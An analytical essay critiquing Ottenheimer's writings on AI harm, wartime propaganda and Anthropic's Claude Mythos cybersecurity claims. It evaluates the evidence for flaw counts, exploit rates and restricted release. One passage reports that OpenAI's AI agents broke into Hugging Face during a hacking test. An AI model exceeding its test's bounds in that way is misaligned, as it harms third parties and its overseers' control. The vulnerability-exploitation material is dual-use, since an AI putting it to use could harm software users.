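Later in the same slides, Ottenheimer shows the date 7 December 1941 and a remark by Private Joseph Lockard, a radar operator in Hawaii, that until then "the military thought radar was just another toy". The next slide covers sensors that NASA studied in 1986 to protect airliners from wind shear, a sudden change in wind that had killed 500 people since 1964. He then shows a modern aircraft that produces 800 terabytes of data on each flight, with the question "Got Data... Integrity?" The sequence can be read as a short history of sensors,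 in which people first ignore them, then depend on them, and finally collect more data than they can verify.

In Lockard's own story, he and another private detected a very large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north shortly after seven that morning, and they telephoned the warning centre. The lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The bombs fell less than an hour later. The lieutenant had received an accurate radar report but assumed it had an innocent explanation. The story is therefore a better example of the closed learning model than of people dismissing new technology as a toy.

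Ottenheimer returned to Pearl Harbor in 2026, in flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*. He says the attack shocked people only because of Hawaii's beauty and the loss of big ships. This explanation omits the deaths of some 2,400 Americans. "The actual failure", he writes, "was years of threat assessments ignored, warnings dismissed, intelligence misread."

Some evidence supports him. In a 1932 exercise, American carrier aircraft surprised Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning, and in March 1941 two senior officers in Hawaii described a dawn attack from carriers as the most likely danger from the air. But the best-known study, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), argues against reading the record this way. Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack, but they also had many signs pointing to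 Southeast Asia, the Philippines, the Soviet Union, or sabotage by people already in Hawaii. She called the misleading signs noise. After the attack, anybody could pick out the true signals because they knew what had happened.

On Wohlstetter's account, the warnings before Pearl Harbor were mostly "misread" rather than "ignored". Her argument means that anyone who cites neglected warnings after a disaster, whether about fleets or software, needs to show that the warning was specific, that it came beforehand, and that the same people were not also raising many false alarms. Angola meets this standard fairly well, because Davis put his objections in writing before the decision and named the ways in which the plan would fail. Ottenheimer offers nothing so exact for Pearl Harbor, and it is odd that he returned in 2026 to the weaker of his two examples.

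### Wooldridge's warning and Ottenheimer's reply

The 2026 post attacks Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford. According to a newspaper report that Ottenheimer quotes, Wooldridge warned of "a Hindenburg-style disaster that shatters global confidence in the technology". The cause would be commercial pressure on companies to release AI tools before anyone fully understands what they can do or how they fail. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937.

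Ottenheimer argues that AI disasters have already happened. The Hindenburg killed 36 people, fewer than some other airship accidents, but he says it destroyed confidence in airships because they died "on camera in front of reporters". AI harms people one at a time, and companies settle the cases quietly, so no picture forces anyone to act. This is dispersed harm, which falls on many people separately, so that no single event shows its full size. Ottenheimer compares waiting for an AI Hindenburg to climate change denial, because it delays action until something dramatic happens, even though the data is already available.

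He also explains Wooldridge's motives, writing that Wooldridge's "institutional position" requires him to talk about a future risk and not a present reality, and that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, would not reward him for anything else. That is hard to believe given the Royal Society's public notice for the lecture Wooldridge gave there on 18 February, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). The notice, published on the Society's own website, says that current AI systems can't tell what is true, have no sense of the limits of their knowledge and are "comically suggestible". It does not discuss people whom AI has already hurt, so Ottenheimer could still object to that omission, but he could not claim that the Society forbids criticism of AI.

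### What other airships show

If film made the difference, unfilmed crashes should have changed little, but the evidence from American naval airships seems mixed. The Akron went down in a storm off New Jersey in April 1933 with no camera present. The crash killed 73 of the 76 men aboard, about twice the Hindenburg's toll, yet few people now remember it. The US Navy built no more large rigid airships after it lost the Akron's sister ship, the Macon, in 1935.

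The British airship R101 is a harder case for Ottenheimer. It crashed in France at night in October 1930, killing 48 people, and nobody filmed the crash. Britain then gave up airships and scrapped the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer without disaster. The dead included the air minister, Lord Thomson, and several of the programme's leading men. The government was also paying for the whole programme during a depression and could end it with one decision.

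Film therefore explains why people remember the Hindenburg, but it is a much weaker explanation of why a technology ends. Even in 1937, the pictures were not the only cause of the end of airships. The Germans were using flammable hydrogen because they could not get American helium, and aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic route. The R101 supports another of Ottenheimer's complaints, that powerful people act when a disaster reaches them, which he calls a "celebrity-only model of societal risk". It is a fairly strong example because the crash killed the air minister.

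AI in 2026 has many owners and customers in many countries, and no obvious replacement. The history of airships suggests that one horrifying film might therefore do AI less damage than Wooldridge fears. Ottenheimer never raises this objection, although it is better than his complaint about motives.

### Whether AI's harm stays hidden

Ottenheimer lists four specific kinds of present harm, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Tesla's crashes are well documented, and the $243 million verdict over one of them was widely publicized. His statement that an algorithm at the insurer UnitedHealth denies claims and "patients die at home" goes further than the evidence. Families sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used a faulty program to cut off elderly patients' care. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides coverage, and the families' allegations do not prove that a denial killed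 anyone.

He also says that AI-written police reports "fabricate evidence". Such software does make things up. In Heber City, Utah, a program picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background and wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog. The police noticed that error, but a believable one would be more dangerous. Still, "fabricate" suggests an intention to deceive, which software errors don't show.

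The chatbot cases are the most serious, and they fit his theory least well. Several families have sued over the suicides of teenagers who had long conversations with chatbots. Some of the suits ended in settlements, as he would expect, but parents had already testified before the US Senate in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Lawyers, reporters and legislators put separate deaths together until they looked like a pattern, without a film or a single catastrophe to point to.

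Societies usually deal with dispersed harm by counting it. Road accidents kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, mostly a few at a time, and the size of the problem is well known because the government counts the deaths. Ottenheimer writes of "thousands of distributed catastrophes" without giving a count or a source. Anyone who says that harm is too scattered to see especially needs statistics, because a handful of terrible stories is consistent with either a large problem or a small one. He also says that AI failures are "designed" to be scattered. Confidential settlements do keep them apart, but they are scattered mainly because people use these products alone.

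His claim that such failures "never coalesce" into one spectacular event looked weaker by the end of 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. This was a single event with a clear victim and a responsible company, and California sued OpenAI over it in November. Unlike the Hindenburg disaster, the break-in killed nobody and did not make people abandon the technology. But it attracted far more official attention than most denied insurance claims ever will, which gives some support to Ottenheimer's view that attention does not follow the amount of suffering.

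Wooldridge could easily answer most of the post. He can warn of a future shock without denying present harm, and airships had both. The R101 and the Akron had already killed 121 people between them by the time the Hindenburg burned. He also didn't advise anyone to wait. Ottenheimer himself quotes him complaining that companies are releasing products too early, which is a problem to act on before the crash. Wooldridge was predicting what might destroy public confidence, while Ottenheimer was asking whom AI has already hurt and who should answer for it. Ottenheimer's question is more urgent for the families in those lawsuits, but he could have asked it without accusing Wooldridge of hiding the answer.

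## Propaganda and hype: from wartime euphemism to claims about AI models

Ottenheimer calls himself a "disinformation historian", and he reads technology announcements much as he reads war propaganda. He picks out the flattering word, compares it with what happened and asks who gains if people believe it. In flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, he lists the signs he looks for: the writer starts from the conclusion, chooses examples to fit it, adds an authority's signature, ends with urgency and leaves out anything that could prove the claim wrong.

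Ottenheimer thinks the method carries over from war to business because modern American marketing began in the government's propaganda office of the First World War. Edward Bernays did work there before selling publicity to corporations. But advertising agencies were decades old by 1917, and the office recruited advertising men, so the influence ran both ways. A shared origin would prove little anyway, since honest press releases also start with the conclusion and sound urgent, which leaves the missing test as the useful sign.

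### "Precision" in Venezuela

Ottenheimer's January 2026 post on Venezuela concerns cyber operations, not AI. On 3 January, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Twelve days later, The New York Times published *Cyberattack in Venezuela Demonstrated Precision of U.S. Capabilities* (2026), in which unnamed officials credited hackers with cutting the city's power. On flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer contrasted the word "precision" with the 150 aircraft, city-wide blackout, wrecked substations and more than 40 deaths. He says the people who gain are politicians and arms makers with expensive technology to sell. He also judged the raid against ten tests from the laws of war and just-war theory, finding that it failed nine and marking the other "uncertain".

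Other observers shared his doubts about the hacking. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes "fundamental ambiguity about what cyber delivered". According to Ars Technica's *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026), electricity experts thought the decayed grid could have failed by itself, and Venezuela's government blamed missiles at least in part.

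Ottenheimer exaggerates in the other direction with his headline "150 Planes Bombing Venezuelan Infrastructure to Rubble". The 150 include early-warning aircraft, helicopters and drones, according to the Chinese security firm Antiy's *Speculative Analysis and Correlation Study on the Cyber Operations Capability Spectrum*. He also leaves out how long the blackout reportedly lasted. Ars Technica, citing the Times, reports that most of Caracas lost power for a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro lost it for three days. The cyberattack could have caused the short outage and bombs the long one. "Precision" may therefore be a fair description of the cyberattack but not of the raid, and Ottenheimer is right to object when readers mistake the cyberattack for the raid.

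### Molotov's bread baskets

In the post, Ottenheimer compares another official phrase, "law enforcement", with Soviet propaganda. He writes that in 1939 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed that Soviet aircraft were dropping food on starving Finns. The Finns named the cluster bombs "Molotov bread baskets" and called their own petrol bombs a drink to go with the bread. Histories of the war often repeat this story. Ottenheimer muddles it slightly by first attributing the phrase "Molotov bread baskets" to Soviet propaganda, though by his own account it was a Finnish joke.

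In both cases, officials claimed that a bombing campaign had a peaceful purpose. But Molotov denied that there were any bombs and invented the hunger, whereas American officials boasted of the attack, and Maduro was under indictment in the United States. "Law enforcement" is a misleading description of a real event, which makes it harder to refute than a plain lie. The comparison with Finland therefore makes the American case look simpler than it is.

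### The atomic bomb and Japan's surrender

Ottenheimer compares claims of "precision" to the belief that the atomic bomb made Japan surrender. He calls this belief "debunked" and says the Soviet invasion of Japanese-controlled Manchuria forced the surrender. In his view, crediting the bomb in 1945 served the same function as crediting hackers in 2026, because both stories promote a new weapon and leave out what happened on the ground.

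The events came too close together for dates alone to show why Japan surrendered. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded early on the 9th, and the Americans bombed Nagasaki later that morning. Emperor Hirohito backed surrender that night.

The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa makes the best case for Ottenheimer's view in *Racing the Enemy* (2005). Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would broker better terms, and Hasegawa argues that the Soviet invasion destroyed this hope and did more than the bombs to force a decision. Sadao Asada had argued the opposite in a 1998 article, pointing out that Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the invasion, that the war had to end. Asada also thought the bomb let the army surrender without admitting defeat in the field. Richard Frank also gives the bomb more weight in *Downfall*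 (1999). Hirohito's statements support both sides. He mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb" in his broadcast of 15 August, but his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb.

"Debunked" is therefore wrong, because historians still disagree and the two shocks may have worked together. The comparison is also weak because the bomb certainly destroyed Hiroshima, even if it may not have ended the war, whereas in Caracas it is unclear whether hackers cut the power at all. A closer match for "precision" is President Truman's description of Hiroshima to Americans on 9 August as "a military base", when most of the dead were civilians.

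If someone gains from a historical claim, that is a good reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. American airmen had reason to credit the atomic bomb with Japan's surrender, and Moscow had reason to credit its own army.

### The missing evidence for Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Ottenheimer applied the same suspicion to an AI company, Anthropic. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that more than 40 companies would take part. They would share $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and Anthropic would donate another $4 million to open-source security.

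Ottenheimer replied six days later with flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Anthropic had claimed thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. He searched for evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 244-page technical report on the model, and found seven pages on cybersecurity with no count of the flaws. The figure came from a blog post and the Glasswing announcement, which referred readers back to the card. He could find no list of flaws by severity, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with the automated tools programmers already use. Outsiders had not replicated the results, and no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding.

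He also criticized Anthropic's test on the Firefox web browser. By his account, Mythos turned known flaws into working attacks in 72.4 percent of 250 trials, but the rate fell to 4.4 percent when Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. The press repeated only the first number, and he is right that readers needed both. But he treats 4.4 percent as a measure of the model's general ability, even though some of the remaining flaws may have been useless to any attacker. Finding out would require testing human experts on the same flaws.

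### Two earlier computer scares

The title alludes to Aesop's boy who cried wolf, and Ottenheimer adds a running comparison with a 2022 animated film about sea monsters. He also uses two historical cases of alarm about computers.

The first case begins in 1983, when Milwaukee teenagers known as the 414s broke into computers at Los Alamos and some hospitals. Ronald Reagan watched the film *WarGames* and asked his top general whether something like it could happen. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency authority over many civilian government computers. Ottenheimer says the response was permanent even though the harm was negligible.

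However, Reagan saw the film in June, before the break-ins became news, so the teenagers did not prompt his question. Ottenheimer also omits the general's answer that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The response did not last, either, since Congress moved responsibility for civilian systems to another agency in 1987 and the first President Bush replaced the directive in 1990.

The second case is a better match. In 1992 John McAfee predicted that the Michelangelo virus would infect five million computers. Ottenheimer puts the real number at a few thousand and says that antivirus sales tripled. McAfee sold antivirus software, and his customers could not check his forecast. Those are the features that matter in the Mythos case. The small toll doesn't quite prove that the alarm was false, because the warnings led some people to clean their machines in time.

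The fable is an awkward choice for a sceptic, since the wolf does come in the end.

### Glasswing as a cartel

When a reader questioned the word "cartel", Ottenheimer defended it in flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?* on 15 April. He begins with how researchers have generally disclosed software flaws since 1988, when the first computer emergency response team opened after the Morris worm. They tell the software's maker in private, wait for a fix and then publish. Anthropic's publicity broke with the private part of that custom. But Anthropic was also withholding a tool for finding flaws, which the precedents of 1988 don't cover.

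Ottenheimer also thinks Glasswing meets the description of a cartel under the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade, though he adds that he isn't a lawyer. Glasswing's members compete with one another, and early access could show each of them the weaknesses in its rivals' products. Anthropic, as the intermediary, was subsidising them with credits.

Madhavi Singh warns in ProMarket's *Project Glasswing* that the programme "could contravene antitrust law". She wants regulators to ensure it doesn't become a front for a cartel, while Ottenheimer says it already is one. A commenter on his first post proposed the term "private gatekeeping structure", which fits the public facts better than "cartel".

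He makes a stronger criticism than the label when he asks who decides that a model is too dangerous to release, on what evidence, and who can hold them to account. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026), co-written by his former recruiter, similarly argued that week that a democracy should not leave such choices to a profit-making company. The objection applies even if Mythos is dangerous, since private control of it would then matter more.

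Ottenheimer also held the government to his standard. When officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable and Mythos models, he defended the company in flyingpenguin's *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*. He complained that the officials had acted on a report that almost nobody was allowed to read.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Critics said that Ottenheimer undervalued the step from finding a flaw to building a working attack. His main evidence that Mythos was nothing special came from AISLE, an AI-security start-up. AISLE pointed eight freely available models at a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised it. In the same post, Ottenheimer dismisses one of Anthropic's benchmarks as an "open-book exam" because Mythos received a description of what to look for, but AISLE's test has the same fault.

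Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher behind the FreeBSD finding, wrote to Ottenheimer about it. Ottenheimer had suggested that an older model found the flaw, and he corrected this on flyingpenguin on 21 April. Carlini also told him that the showcase was the attack, which Mythos had written by itself within software Carlini had set up. Ottenheimer kept his conclusion and replied that outsiders had built an attack with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They did so after FreeBSD had announced the flaw, so they did not have to find it.

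Another commenter cited a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Ottenheimer answered, fairly, that the simulation lacked active defenders and that the institute could not say how Mythos would fare against a well-defended system. He then said he had never denied that Mythos was an improvement, but his post had called its advance "little more than a rounding error".

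### The 271 Firefox flaws

On 21 April Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, said that early access to Mythos had helped it find 271 security flaws fixed in that week's Firefox release, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Ottenheimer checked the number against Mozilla's security advisory for the release and found only three entries that credited Claude, as he reported in flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026).

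A reader soon passed on an explanation from a Mozilla developer. Mozilla's staff had found the flaws themselves, using Mythos, so the advisory did not credit Anthropic, and Mozilla groups such internal finds into a few combined entries. This explains most of the gap. Ottenheimer responded by calling it "attribution fraud". In June he was still telling company boards, in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026), that the 271 came down to "roughly three".

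In his later post on Mozilla, Ottenheimer makes one good argument, but he also wrongly argues that three claims cannot all be true: Mozilla's earlier security work was rigorous, 271 flaws survived it, and Mythos was necessary to find them. They can all be true if Mythos finds flaws that the earlier tools missed. Ottenheimer assumes that existing tools would have found these flaws with more effort, which is the point in dispute.

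Ottenheimer's good argument is that Mozilla published no figure for the older model, Opus 4.6, to compare with Mythos. Mozilla had improved its own search software at the same time as it changed models, and it admitted that Opus 4.6 had already found many flaws in the same system. In *More Mythos and Mozilla*, Stiennon quotes Mozilla's head of security, Stephanie Domas, who said that fixes rose from 31 in a release a year earlier to 423 in April 2026. She too credited the search system as well as the model. The increase shows that AI helped Mozilla a great deal, but it can't show how much of the help came from Mythos. Ottenheimer proposes running Mythos and the existing tools on the same code and publishing what each one finds, which would show how much Mythos added.

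### What could be checked in April, and what proved true

Ottenheimer tends to treat an unverified claim as a false one, but he was mostly right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims in April. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them, but it could have published a false-alarm rate or a comparison with older tools without helping attackers. In a November post about cyberattacks blamed on Iran, Ottenheimer summarized his rule as "publish what can be checked", and Anthropic had not done enough of that at launch.

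Ottenheimer gives the flaw counts from Anthropic's May update. Mythos reported 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202, confirmed 1,587 as real and judged 1,094 to be high or critical, so Mythos overrated more than a third of the checked group. But if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious, and the claim of "thousands" was probably true. Some doubt remains because Anthropic's own staff did some of the checking.

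Ottenheimer prefers to compare the 23,019 findings with the 75 flaws that had been fixed. But Anthropic had disclosed only 530, and programmers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The fair rate is 75 out of 530, or 14 percent, and the work was still at an early stage. His complaint about who got help is stronger. Anthropic's tools had patched more than 2,100 flaws for paying customers in three weeks, while volunteer maintainers received reports.

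Results varied between projects. Palo Alto Networks said that scanning its products with Mythos led to an advisory covering 26 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), compared with a usual monthly count below five. Ottenheimer disputes this on flyingpenguin. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stresses in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the flaw found there was a "singular one". Ottenheimer says that the original report to the project had claimed five.

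Ottenheimer's strongest argument was that Mythos was not the only model that could do such work. His June briefing cites the engineer Niels Provos, who in 1998 introduced a flaw into the OpenBSD operating system that Anthropic later showcased. Provos found that flaw again, along with new ones, using two public Claude models and a freely available model from another developer. In a later post on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer described how an amateur used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least fourteen companies. Both cases undermine Anthropic's claim to a special capability. They also undermine Ottenheimer's April advice that companies should refuse any special budget for defence against "AI hackers", because if ordinary models can do this, the danger is wider than Anthropic's announcement implied.

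Whether Mythos was too dangerous to release is harder to judge, because if a restriction works, no disaster occurs to show that it was needed. Two months after the launch, Anthropic added guardrails and began selling access to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus takes this as proof of a routine he calls "scare, hype, release", which he traces to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Some of the same people worked on both launches. But the guardrails changed what Anthropic was releasing, and the delay gave software makers time for repairs, so the later sale doesn't prove that an open release in April would have been safe. In October Anthropic was still vetting security professionals who wanted to use its models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safety blocks. This suggests the restrictions were more than a publicity stunt,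 though a company can also sell exclusive access.
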